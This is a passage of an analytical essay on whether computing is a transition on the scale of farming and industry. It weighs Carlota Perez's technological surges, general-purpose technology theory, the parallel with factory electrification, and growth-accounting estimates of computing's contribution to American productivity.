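The sequence of food, energy and information is inconsistent, because it puts computing third, after farming and industry, only by changing what it measures from one stage to the next. Food is a form of energy, and Morris's index counts it together with fuel, so a history of energy has only two great changes, farming and industry. A history of information would include language, writing, printing, the telegraph and computing, but not farming. *Digital Technologies, Ethical Questions, and the Need of an Informational Framework* describes how the philosopher Luciano Floridi divides history into three periods by how people handle information. The first of these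 periods ends with the invention of writing.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the measure changes because the limit did, and Porat's figures give this some support. A society that moves a third of its workforce into handling information in seventy years has presumably run short of people to handle it. But by the same test, computing seems to have only partly removed the shortage. Tractors and fertiliser helped to cut farming to 3% of American jobs. Decades of cheap computing have reduced the number of typists and bookkeepers but have not similarly shrunk information work as a whole, because people still have to read the reports and decide what to do about them.

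That distinction also matters for the objection that writing and printing made it much easier to store and copy information without producing a visible break in the world's growth. Computing differs from printing because a program can carry out its instructions unattended, while a book has no effect until somebody reads it. The defenders' case is therefore strongest for processing information. But processing is also where machines can do the least of what people do, because much of it requires judgement that people could not, until recently, write down as instructions.

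Computing still depends on food and energy. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* describes energy and information as interdependent throughout the history of life, with energy needed to store information and information needed to direct energy. Even Gillings and colleagues expect digital growth to require either more power or a major invention. This dependence seems to me a weak objection to calling computing a transition, since industrial societies still needed food. Industry counts as a transition because fewer people had to spend their lives growing food, and a third transition would not have to end the need for energy.

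Finally, defenders reply that early farming also looked minor for millennia and that it came in two stages. P2P Foundation's *Production Principles and Production Revolutions* sets out Grinin's version, in which people first worked small plots with hoes and only much later took up irrigation and the plough. Anyone judging farming by its first stage would have badly underrated it, and today's computers may belong to a similarly early stage.

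Computing compares less favourably with farming if time is measured in doublings of the economy. On the figures Karnofsky cites, the number of people doubled only a little more than once between 10,000 and 7000 BCE. World output has doubled more than four times since 1950, so by this measure computing has already had longer to show its effects than farming had in its first three thousand years. In calendar time, it has had about eighty years, or three generations. Which measure is right depends on what slows a new technology down. If the obstacle is investment, a fast-growing economy should overcome it sooner, but if people have to grow up with a technology before they reorganise their lives around it, three generations is a short time.

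## Computing as one wave within the industrial era

Many economists who study innovation think a major group of technologies takes fifty or sixty years to spread through an economy, so they would not find three generations a surprisingly long wait. They see computing as the latest of about five such groups since 1770. If they are right, computing should be compared with the railways and the assembly line rather than with farming.

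### How a wave works

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev claimed that prices and output in capitalist countries rise and fall in waves of 50 to 60 years. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, linked each wave to new technologies in *Business Cycles* (1939) and assumed that markets recovered from each slump without help. Christopher Freeman and Francisco Louçã dropped that assumption in *As Time Goes By* (2001) and argued that institutions played a large part in the recovery. The best-known version comes from Freeman's colleague Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar. She traces this history in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), and recalls that she and Freeman suspected that economies turn upwards once their institutions match the new technologies.

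In Perez's account, a wave begins when the industries of the previous one mature at about the same time, their profits fall, and investors look for other opportunities. Meanwhile some material or source of energy has become very cheap, and inventors build new products around it. Established firms resist because their managers, machines and habits suit the old methods. Financiers can move their money more easily than firms can change these, so they back the newcomers.

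Early successes then attract more money than the new firms can use well, and share prices stop tracking profits. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, argues that these bubbles are useful. A railway or telephone network is worth little until it covers most of a country, and it takes years to earn a profit. Speculators will pay for one because they hope to resell their shares within months, whereas patient investors might never do so. In 1847, at the height of the railway mania, British railway investment reached about 7% of national income.

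The network survives the crash. People who have lost jobs or savings press governments to restrain finance and share the gains more widely. If governments manage this, the new technology spreads to the rest of the economy. Perez calls the years up to the crash "installation", the slump after it the "turning point", and the years of wide use "deployment" or a "golden age". Her favourite example is mass production, which needed mass consumption. After the Second World War, governments encouraged suburban housing and built welfare states, and workers could then afford the cars and appliances that factories had learned to make cheaply.

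Perez calls the waves "great surges of development" and counts five:

| Start | Opening event | Main input | New infrastructure | Crash | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Arkwright's mill at Cromford | Water power | Canals | 1793 | Great British leap |
| 1829 | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive | Coal | Railways, telegraph | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Carnegie's steel plant | Steel | Transcontinental railways, steamship lines, ocean telegraph | 1890–93 | Belle Époque |
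| 1908 | Ford's Model T | Oil | Highways, airports, electricity and telephone networks | 1929 | Post-war boom |
| 1971 | Intel's microprocessor | Microelectronics | The internet | 2000 and 2007–08 | None yet |

### The computer surge

On this account, mass production was running short of new products and customers by about 1970, and expensive oil soon hurt every industry that relied on it. The microprocessor gave investors a new place to put their money. Technology shares boomed and collapsed in 1983 and again in 1987, but recovered quickly enough to make people more confident. The main bubble followed the American government's decision to hand the internet to private companies in the 1990s.

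Between 1997 and the peak in 2000, American technology stocks rose by about 300%, and their share of total stock market value rose from 12% to 35%. The market as a whole rose by a little over 60%, so stocks outside technology must have gained only about a fifth. On NASDAQ, the exchange that specialised in technology companies, average share prices passed 200 times annual earnings, while the profits of non-financial companies had barely changed since 1996.

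The crash of 2000 should have led to reform, and Perez has several explanations for why it didn't. Most of the losses fell on NASDAQ, the recession was short, and central banks cut interest rates sharply after the attacks of September 2001. China and the former Soviet countries had also joined the world market, bringing new customers and very cheap labour. Finance soon inflated a second bubble in housing and credit, which burst in 2007–08. Perez treats the two crashes together as the equivalent of 1929.

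The golden age still didn't arrive. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, dates the current turning point from 2007 and marks its end date with question marks. Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022) describes her as puzzling over an anomaly in her own model in a 2022 article about the delay. Her summary in *Articles and Blogs* gives six reasons, mainly China and a global financial system detached from production. She told Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, that both installation and the turning point were now the longest on record.

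### How regular are the waves?

Kondratiev's data covered only about two and a half waves. He removed a long-term trend from each series and smoothed the remainder with a nine-year average. In 1927 his colleague Eugen Slutsky showed that averaging random numbers can produce convincing waves.

Later tests have produced conflicting results. Korotayev and Tsirel's *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (2010) found a cycle of 52 to 53 years in world growth rates from 1870 to 2007. Solomou's *Phases of Economic Growth, 1850–1973* (1987) found shorter and less regular swings in the leading economies, but no long wave. The positive result is hard to trust because the 137 years of data cover fewer than three such cycles, with two world wars and the Depression in the middle. Prices gave Kondratiev his clearest evidence, but in most countries they have risen almost every year since the Second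 World War, so they no longer show the falling half of the wave.

Perez's own dates are not very regular either. These are the gaps between them, with the computer surge counted up to 2026:

| Surge | Start to crash | Length of the slump | Start to next surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals and mills | 22 years | 4 years | 58 years |
| Railways | 18 years | 2 years | 46 years |
| Steel | 15–18 years | 5 years | 33 years |
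| Mass production | 21 years | 4 years in Europe, 14 in the US | 63 years |
| Computing | 29 or 36 years | 19 years so far | 55 years so far |

The gap between crash and golden age was previously at most fourteen years, but it is now at least nineteen. A forecaster in 2000 who relied on the first four rows would have expected deployment by about 2014.

The dates also depend on who chooses them. In a 2021 article on his site Stratechery, Ben Thompson used Perez's phases to argue that the golden age had already happened. On his reading, the dotcom crash was the turning point, the next two decades brought the internet to over four billion people, and the surge was mature by 2021. Perez had said in 2019 that the present resembled the 1930s. Both readings fit the phases reasonably well, though they place the present at points decades apart in the surge.

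Starting dates have the same problem. If a surge begins when its main input starts getting cheaper, the computer surge would have started around 1944, the most likely date for the break in the cost of calculation in Nordhaus's figures. Perez starts it in 1971 and treats earlier computers as forerunners. Her dates for the Belle Époque also vary. Her 2012 article places it after the slump of 1890–95, but in the 2025 interview she dates it from 1871 to 1914. The later version matches the usual dates in French history, but it would put the whole installation of steel, including the crash, inside or next to steel's own golden age.

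Perez's defence is that a surge, in her sense, is the spread of a group of technologies through an economy and a society, not a cycle in output. She gave up the term "long waves" because it leads people to expect regular upswings and downswings in growth, and she says the regularities of a surge can't be reduced to economic totals. This is a fair answer to Solomou, because a historian can show that railways and then cars each went through speculation, a crash and wider use without finding a 50-year rhythm in GDP.

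However, this defence makes the theory harder to test. Perez also says that a golden age comes only if governments make the right choices, so the absence of one doesn't count against her theory. She does offer some measurable evidence. For example, the richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of the country's income before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, and about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. That fits her account of installation and deployment, but it covers only two surges in one country. The mechanism seems useful for explaining why investors overbuild new networks, and much less useful for predicting timing.

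### Three revolutions, four or five

Other writers divide the same 250 years differently. The most common scheme counts computing as the third industrial revolution, after steam and electricity. Perez (2016), the first piece in the series *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, notes that Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, built on this scheme when he announced a fourth revolution. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee recognise only two periods, one in which machines replaced muscle and one, just beginning, in which they replace brainpower.

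Scientific American's *Not So Revolutionary* also counts only two revolutions, but it puts both before 1920 and denies that computing is a third. It argues that earlier inventions took most Americans off the farm, which changed family life, and that nothing since has had as large an effect.

The physicist Robert Ayres, like Perez, counts five transformations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give his dates as 1770–1800, 1825–1850, 1860–1900, 1930–1950 and from about 1980. Ayres treats the first two together as the first industrial revolution, and the third as possibly equivalent to the second industrial revolution. Computing can therefore be counted as third or fifth with little change in the history being described. Ayres and Perez both count five, but they disagree about what some of the transformations were. He centers his 1930–1950 transformation on synthetic materials and electronics,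 while she centers hers on cars and mass production from 1908.

Whether steam and railways count as one revolution or two is mostly a choice about how finely to divide history, so evidence can settle only part of the question. But Perez gives three tests that an outsider could apply to a new technology: whether it lowers costs across the economy, whether the skills and knowledge behind its parts reinforce one another, and whether it brings a new infrastructure that enlarges markets. Perez says solar and wind power fail the second test because expertise in one doesn't make anyone an expert in the other. These tests would be more convincing if somebody applied them to a long list of technologies without knowing which ones Perez had picked.

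Researchers could also look for separate rises in productivity. Five waves would imply distinct rises from railways and from steel, while a single machine age would imply steadier growth. Overlaps would make the rises harder to tell apart, since Ford launched the Model T while Europe's steel boom was still under way.

### Does AI belong to the computing surge?

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) argues that AI is part of the computing surge because it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, and all three mechanise mental work. She distinguishes a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution, which needs a group of linked inventions. Her closest parallel is plastics. In the 1930s, nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber spread into almost every industry, destroyed skills and ruined some countries that exported natural materials, but they belonged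 to the age of oil and mass production that was already under way.

She has kept to this position since. *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, on Perez's website, describes AI as a third boost to the computing surge, after the microprocessor and the internet, and in the 2025 interview she called it the "latest addition". She also expects another crash. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she says in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). That column put spending on data centres by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion over 2025 and 2026. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) later reported that the four companies planned to spend nearly that much in 2026 alone, though its figure covers all capital spending.

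Some writers think AI begins a new wave. Kishtainy thinks it is probably both a separate general-purpose technology, on a level with steam, electricity and computing, and a new method of invention. Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, accepts Perez's framework but puts AI at the centre of a new surge. Battelle (2025), in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?*, sides with Perez against this view but explains the reasoning behind it, which is that the internet has saturated the economy and its largest companies dominate markets and politics, so the next revolution is due. He suspects that technology leaders talk of a new age because it helps them argue against regulation.

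Perez's point about dependence is weaker than it looks, because every surge after the canals relied on earlier technologies. In her own history, some technologies that appeared well into one surge became central to the next. Cheap Bessemer steel, for example, appeared in the 1860s, midway through the railway age, and became the main input of the next surge. She grants that AI could similarly prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps one combining it with biotechnology and new materials. The plastics parallel can also count against her argument, since Ayres places synthetic materials near the start of a new transformation.

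Her test of shared skills gives better support for treating AI as part of the computing wave. AI companies use the same kinds of engineers, chips and networks as the rest of computing, and the biggest spenders are large companies from the internet era. The best argument for a separate wave is that AI may supply a new cheap input. If it makes skilled judgement cheap, as microelectronics did with information, businesses will reorganise around something they could not buy from a computer before.

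### What is still to come

Perez thinks much of the benefit of computing is still ahead. A golden age usually lasts two or three decades, and AI would help spread existing digital technology into health care, manufacturing and poorer countries. The post-war boom is the strongest precedent, but world output grew by only about 5% a year at its fastest. Another boom like that would be far below the 30% a year that economists call explosive growth.

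If AI has started its own surge, more change is coming, but it will take longer to arrive. Earlier surges crashed 15 to 29 years after they began, so one that began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have its main crash between 2037 and 2051, with widespread benefits after that. A crash in the next few years would fit Perez's account better, although it could also be an early setback like those of 1983 and 1987.

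The two views also lead to different advice. Perez thinks governments should leave room for experiment early in a surge and steer the technology firmly from the middle onwards. If AI is part of the computing surge, then by her reasoning governments should already be steering it.

Neither view predicts or rules out a transition on the scale of farming or industry. Perez attributes the fifty-year pace mostly to how slowly people and organisations change. In all five surges, people did the managing, inventing and retraining, so AI that took over much of that work could spread faster than railways or computers did.

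## How a general-purpose technology spreads, and whether computing is one

Like Perez, economists who study general-purpose technologies expect long delays, but they explain these without waves, bubbles or golden ages. They start from the firms that improve a technology and the firms that use it. Each side earns more when the other invests, but neither can make the other invest.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out this theory in a 1995 paper, which is also the source of the usual three-part definition: wide use, continued improvement and further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, note that most technologies have all three features to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree.

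The part about invention is the least obvious. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders had to use the method to develop a separate variety for each district. Computers help inventors in a similar way, but with the design of drugs, aircraft and other computers rather than a single crop.

### Why both sides invest too little

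If a chipmaker halves the price of computing, a bank can afford software that checks every loan application, and a hospital can afford a better scanner. Both then buy more chips, and the larger market makes the next improvement in chips worth funding.

The loop runs more slowly than it could because the chipmaker can't charge its customers the full value they get from its chips. The bank has the same problem, since its new software increases the chipmaker's sales but earns it no share of them.

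A small example shows how much this can matter. Let z be what the chipmaker invests and a what the bank invests, and suppose that together they produce a gain of

z + a + za

The last term is there because each investment makes the other more useful. Let the costs be z² and a². One firm that owned both businesses would do best with z = a = 1, for a gain of 3 and a cost of 2. Now suppose the two firms are separate and each receives half the gain. The chipmaker then does best by choosing

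z = (1 + a) / 4

and the bank's choice follows the same rule, so each invests only one third. Without the za term, splitting the gain would have cut investment by half. Here it falls by two thirds, because each firm also cuts back in response to the other's caution.

Users also affect one another. People who bought graphics chips to play video games helped pay for processors that scientists later used for other purposes, but the players did not consider that benefit when they bought the chips.

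A very large customer can start the loop. In the early 1960s the American armed forces and space programme bought nearly all the integrated circuits produced, at prices no ordinary business would have paid. Manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and commercial buyers followed.

### Why output can stall

Using a new technology well takes work that produces nothing to sell at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and for three years it takes ten of them off production to write software and redesign procedures. Output falls to 90 units a day while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new system then lets the 100 workers make 120 units a day, the firm makes up the lost output in another year and a half. Economists call this fall and later rise in measured productivity a J-curve.

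In Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a new general-purpose technology has little effect until firms have developed enough software, machines or other inputs to go with it. In the meantime, output and productivity across the economy grow slowly or even fall. In their companion paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), industries adopt the technology one after another, each with its own slump and recovery, before sustained growth sets in. They apply this model to the transistor, which makers of hearing aids took up in the early 1950s, long before most carmakers did.

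But a stall isn't inevitable. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, point out that economists designed the early models to produce a stall. Those models allow only one general-purpose technology at a time, and they assume that everybody recognises it when it arrives and can predict its value over its whole life, which nobody could have done for the computer in 1945.

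Lasers show that a technology can spread without much disruption. Astronomers, surgeons and supermarkets all use them, often for tasks where they have no substitute. Yet lasers fitted into existing workplaces so easily that they had no visible effect on national productivity. Whether growth slows is therefore poor evidence of whether a general-purpose technology is spreading.

### From one engine to many motors

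Electricity is the best-known case of a long delay. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a shaft running through the building, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that small steam engines were too inefficient for the owner to give each workshop its own.

The shaft determined how people worked. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near it, regardless of where they came in the production process. According to History News Network, factories were built several floors high around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Buildings also had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts.

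Many factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts and belts, as New England textile mills did around 1900. This changed little about the work. Other factories adopted "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter buildings and arrange the machines in the order workers used them.

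Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change from 1880 to 1930. Factories used less energy to drive their machinery, but he concludes that they benefited more from getting greater output from the same equipment and labour.

Generating stations opened in New York and London in 1881. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that 18 years later only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half. By 1930 electricity provided 80% of factory power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

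Factory owners had sensible reasons to delay switching to electric power. A steam plant that still ran well was already paid for, and a new layout often required a new building. Power companies took time to extend their lines and lower their prices. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design a factory without shafts.

The productivity gains became large only after the First World War. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major branches of American manufacturing. In the exception, transport equipment, it had already grown unusually fast in the 1910s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to the new electric factory, which saved on buildings and machinery as well as labour.

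An improvement across so many industries at once suggests a common cause, though electricity may not have been the only one. Immigration to the United States fell sharply in the same years, which made labour scarcer and gave manufacturers another reason to reorganise. There is also little direct evidence from individual factories, because the original returns of the manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* uses reports from North Carolina's labour department to fill part of that gap.

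### David's parallel with computers

David wrote in 1990, when economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even as computers spread. He compared his readers with someone looking at electricity in 1900. The first practical light bulbs (1879) and power stations (1881) were then about twenty years old, as the memory chip and the microprocessor, which he dated to 1969 and 1970, were in 1990. The observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

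Working methods offer a close parallel. An office that gives its typists word processors but keeps the same forms, approvals and filing system has done roughly what the mill did when it replaced its steam engine. The office gains more if it also stops using the forms.

The parallel is weaker as a forecast. About forty years passed between the first power stations and the productivity gains of the early 1920s, and the same interval from 1970 would put the computer's payoff around 2010. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and had faded by then. David did not claim that the two technologies had to follow the same timetable, and one earlier case could hardly support such a claim. His later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the comparison against sceptics and argues that several supposedly competing explanations of the slow start are parts of the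 same transition.

### Electricity and computing side by side

Jovanovic and Rousseau tested the comparison with American data that ran to about 2003. They date the start of each era from the year the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry, and the end from the year its share levelled off:

| | Electricity | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the era | 1894 | 1971 |
| Adoption stopped accelerating | about 1905 | about 1997 |
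| Adoption levelled off | about 1929 | not by 2003 |
| Spread among industries | fairly even | very uneven |
| Fall in price, relative to consumer prices | tenfold in about a century | 10,000-fold in about 40 years |
| Surge in patents per person | 1900–1930 | after 1977, and larger |

Electricity therefore did better on breadth, and computing on improvement and invention. Some industries had more than 5% of their capital in computers and software by 1975, while others hardly used them before 1985. Households adopted personal computers about as fast as they had adopted electricity, which nearly 70% of homes had after 35 years. Computers spread more slowly than their falling prices would suggest. Jovanovic and Rousseau think that having to learn to use a computer held households back, much as the cost of wiring remote areas had delayed electricity. Falling prices may also have encouraged some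 buyers to wait.

The adoption dates for electricity and computing are only loosely comparable. For electricity, Jovanovic and Rousseau measured the share of factory horsepower that came from motors, which could approach 100%. For computing, they measured the share of the capital stock made up of computers and software, which could not come close to 100% because firms still need buildings and vehicles. A 1% share therefore means something different in each case. The price comparison also exaggerates computing's advantage, because the computer index accounts for improvements in the machines, while the electricity index is the price of a kilowatt-hour and leaves out improvements in motors. Even so, prices fell by about 21% a year for computers and 2.3% for electricity, and better motors can't plausibly account for all of that difference.

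Patents can multiply because the law has changed, but Jovanovic and Rousseau cite a study that found the 1990s surge was worldwide and not systematically related to changes in national policy. Trademark registrations, which patent law does not affect, rose at much the same times as patents.

New firms, which have no old machines or habits to protect, also did well in both eras. New stock-market listings surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977, and firms listed sooner after their founding. General Electric listed after 14 years, Intel after 4 and Amazon after 3, whereas Procter & Gamble, founded in 1837, listed after 92. But Jovanovic and Rousseau found no statistically significant link between how many new firms an industry had and how much electricity or computing it adopted. Booming share prices may explain the rise in listings as much as the technologies do.

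They concluded that computing's full effect was still to come, and expected faster growth in the first half of this century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth has not been faster so far, a quarter of the way into the century. But that forecast was separate from their classification of computing as a general-purpose technology. Computing's weakest result was its uneven spread across industries, which has become much more even since 2003. Few industries in the rich world now work without computers. Bekar and colleagues also cite a study of Danish industries from 1966 to 2007, which found that steady improvements in computing and communications had raised productivity across the economy.

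### What patents can and can't test

Patents offer a more direct test of breadth, because an inventor's patent cites the earlier ones it builds on. If later patents in many different fields cite an invention, it has presumably been useful for many purposes. Economists usually measure this as

G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the share of citations that come from one field. A patent that only chemists cite scores 0. If its citations come equally from two fields, the score is 0.5, and with four fields it is 0.75.

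In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied this measure to electricity, which most economists regard as the model case. They found that electrical patents were highly original but less general than chemical ones. Later inventors also cited the electrical patents less often and stopped citing them sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

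Bekar and colleagues think the result reflects patents more than it reflects electricity. The citations came from 1976 to 2002, when people could hardly do anything at work or at home without electricity, but the inventor of a new refrigerator had no reason to cite a patent on generating current. A technology that everyone takes for granted may therefore score worse than a newer and narrower one. Much of electricity's benefit also came from new factory layouts, most of which never appeared in a patent. The classification put some electrical inventions in other fields. For example, Moser and Nicholas credited an improved electric contact, one of the general inventions on their list, to chemistry because it relied on a new alloy.

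These are good reasons to distrust the ranking. Bekar and colleagues go further, arguing that no patent test could show that a technology is not general-purpose, because evidence of wider use might always turn up. That makes the label rather too hard to refute. They accept, though, that someone could rule out a simple product by listing all its uses and finding a substitute for each, and that a claim becomes doubtful when nobody can find the defining characteristics.

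Researchers have also used patents to argue that genetic engineering and nanotechnology are general-purpose technologies. Moser and Nicholas left out computers and communications for lack of data, so their negative result doesn't apply directly to computing. But if patents can fail to show the breadth of electricity, a high score for computing would be weak evidence that it is a general-purpose technology.

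### Is the label too loose?

In a 2008 paper, the economic historian Alexander Field asked whether economic history needs the concept of a general-purpose technology. In his 2011 book, he argued that having many uses is a poor guide to a technology's importance. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, had enormous effects although it did only one job, while the felt-tip pen has countless uses and barely matters to productivity. Bekar and colleagues reply to this 2011 version of his criticism.

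Field also doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common for one category to explain all three. He complains that theorists get the history wrong, with many treating the dynamo as the decisive invention in electricity. Inventors had been working on dynamos for decades, he says, but the steam turbine made commercial power possible.

Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter definition. Their general-purpose technology must

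- develop together with a group of supporting technologies,
- make many later inventions possible,
- lead to changes in economic, social or political life,
- have no close substitute,
- have uses across most of the economy, and
- start out crude and improve over a long period.

The felt-tip pen does not qualify as a general-purpose technology because a pencil will usually do the same job. The cotton gin can be important without being one, since under the theory other technologies can matter too. They largely accept Field's complaint about the dynamo, and now define electricity as the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing current, in which no single machine was decisive.

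Computing easily meets all six conditions. Engineers use computers to design better chips, much of modern banking and science would be impossible without them, and social media has changed politics. Bekar and colleagues say the electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but they see no exact date when it did.

Bekar and colleagues' reply to Field's wider doubt is only partly convincing. They compare the category with "monopoly" or "oligopoly", which economists find useful even though real industries vary continuously. But economists can predict something from those terms, such as higher prices when a single seller controls a market. By Bekar and colleagues' own account, a general-purpose technology may or may not cause a slowdown or a surge. Field is right that such a category is little help to a historian. This matters less for classifying computing,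 because the six conditions describe something real about it whether or not the category predicts growth.

### Most of them did not cause a transition

Economists disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Some accept only steam, electricity and perhaps computing since the Industrial Revolution. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The list includes writing, bronze, the waterwheel, printing, railways, the aeroplane and mass production, and counts the computer and the internet separately.

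Of the 24 technologies, the domestication of plants and the domestication of animals belong to the beginning of farming, and the steam engine and the factory system to the beginning of industry. None of the other twenty began a transition, although several helped to carry one forward. The three-masted sailing ship, for example, opened regular trade across the oceans, moved Europe's commercial centre from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic and made overseas empires possible. Yet world population was still growing by only about a third of a percent a year in the eighteenth century.

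Using the shorter list of general-purpose technologies does little to strengthen the case that computing is a transition like farming or industry. Electricity is on every version of the list, and it spread through an economy that was already industrial. If electricity can fully meet the definition of a general-purpose technology without being a transition, then computing can too.

A general-purpose technology can add to growth for longer than a single useful product because it keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast such technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which stop adding to growth once everyone has them. Howes made a similar point about tractors.

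But a technology can add to growth for longer without making the economy grow faster than before. Bekar and colleagues give a simple explanation based on investment. If technology stands still, each additional machine adds less to output than the last, and growth eventually stops. New technology makes further investment worthwhile again. Depending on how much firms invest, the return on capital may rise, fall or stay the same, even though output ends up higher than it would have without the technology.

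In a 2011 model by Carlaw and Lipsey, growth fades if new general-purpose technologies stop arriving, because the old ones gradually run out of further uses. Growth resumes once new ones arrive again. The arrival of any particular technology has no consistent effect on the growth rate, because several are usually spreading at once and the rises and falls in their contributions to growth tend to cancel out. In such an economy, a technology as important as the computer could be necessary just to maintain the existing growth rate.

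## What computing added to productivity

Economists estimate how much of a country's growth came from computers with growth accounting, the subtraction that leaves total factor productivity as its remainder. Computers can add to growth in two places. Businesses buy them, which gives each worker more equipment. And the companies that make computers and chips get better at it, so the same engineers and factories turn out more computing power. In symbols,

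contribution = (s × growth of computer capital) + (m × growth of efficiency in making computers)

where s is the share of national income that computers earn for their owners, and m is the value of the computers produced as a share of output.

Nobody records s, so economists infer it from what a computer must earn to be worth buying. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, calculate this for a personal computer in 1997. Its owner needed about 4% of its value a year as an ordinary return, 30% to cover depreciation, and another 34% because computer prices were falling that fast. A firm with $1,000 of computers therefore needed to earn about $680 a year from them. Multiplying that rate by the value of all computers in use, then dividing by national income, gives s.

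Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, lists the updated American figures for 1996–2000, which make a complete worked example:

| | Yearly growth | Share | Contribution (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware in use | 35.9% | 1.8% of income | 0.65 |
| Software in use | 22.2% | 2.5% of income | 0.55 |
| Communication equipment in use | 7.9% | 2.0% of income | 0.16 |
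| Efficiency in making computers | 14.2% | 1.6% of output | 0.23 |
| Efficiency in making chips | 49.4% | 0.9% of output | 0.27 |
| Total | | | 1.86 |

The chip row includes only 60% of the product because about that share of chips went into computers. The figures are contributions to growth in output. To find contributions to growth in output per hour, an economist first subtracts the growth of hours worked from the growth of each kind of capital.

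The method assumes that every kind of capital earns the same return after depreciation. It also counts everything computers earned as their contribution and does not account for what firms would have bought instead, so Crafts calls the results gross contributions. It misses spillovers, which are gains that nobody pays for. If one retailer uses computers to reorganise its warehouses and its rivals copy the layout, the rivals' gain ends up in the unexplained remainder.

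### From Solow's remark to the slowdown

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s, while firms bought more computers every year. Economists called this the Solow paradox, and by 1999 they had produced eight common explanations for it, according to one count.

Oliner and Sichel (1994) thought the paradox was "more apparent than real" because computers were too small a part of the economy to have much effect on total growth. In the early 1990s the stock of hardware grew by about 17% a year but earned only 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual economic growth.

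Growth in output per hour then revived to about 2.75% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, nearly double the average of the previous 25 years. In their 2000 paper, Oliner and Sichel credited computing with about two thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in growth from its early 1990s rate. Nearly half a point came from firms using more computers, software and networks, and another quarter of a point from more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them.

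Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, using similar data, put the contribution of hardware in use at 0.36 points a year for 1996–98, about three fifths of Oliner and Sichel's figure. Much of the gap comes from definitions. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services people get from their own homes and cars as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total, and they assumed new equipment takes a year to become productive. When they included communications, software and the production of computers, they got 1.07 points a year for 1995–98.

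Robert Gordon of Northwestern University doubted that using computers had helped at all. He calculated that output per hour in computer manufacturing had grown by 35.1% a year since late 1995, with the industry making up 1.5% of output, compared with 25.1% and 0.9% before. That accounts for

(0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) = 0.3 points

of the acceleration. He attributed the rest to the business cycle and to changes in how statisticians measured prices. On his account, American firms had become much better at making computers, and the firms that bought them had gained nothing extra.

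Industry data count against Gordon's strict version. Crafts cites work by Stiroh showing that industries that used computing heavily contributed most to productivity growth, and Stiroh (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, describes an emerging consensus that both making and using the technology mattered. Later revisions to the data strengthened computing's claim further. The first three rows here come from Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, which uses Oliner and Sichel's revised estimates. The last is from Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*:

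| | Yearly growth in output per hour | From computing | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54% | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.79 | 0.64 |
| 2004–2012 | about 1.5% | 0.64 | about 0.9 |

The last column hardly moves until 2001. On these figures computing accounts for the whole revival, and its fading accounts for the whole slowdown that followed. (The last row uses newer data and slightly different methods, so small differences between it and the others mean little.)

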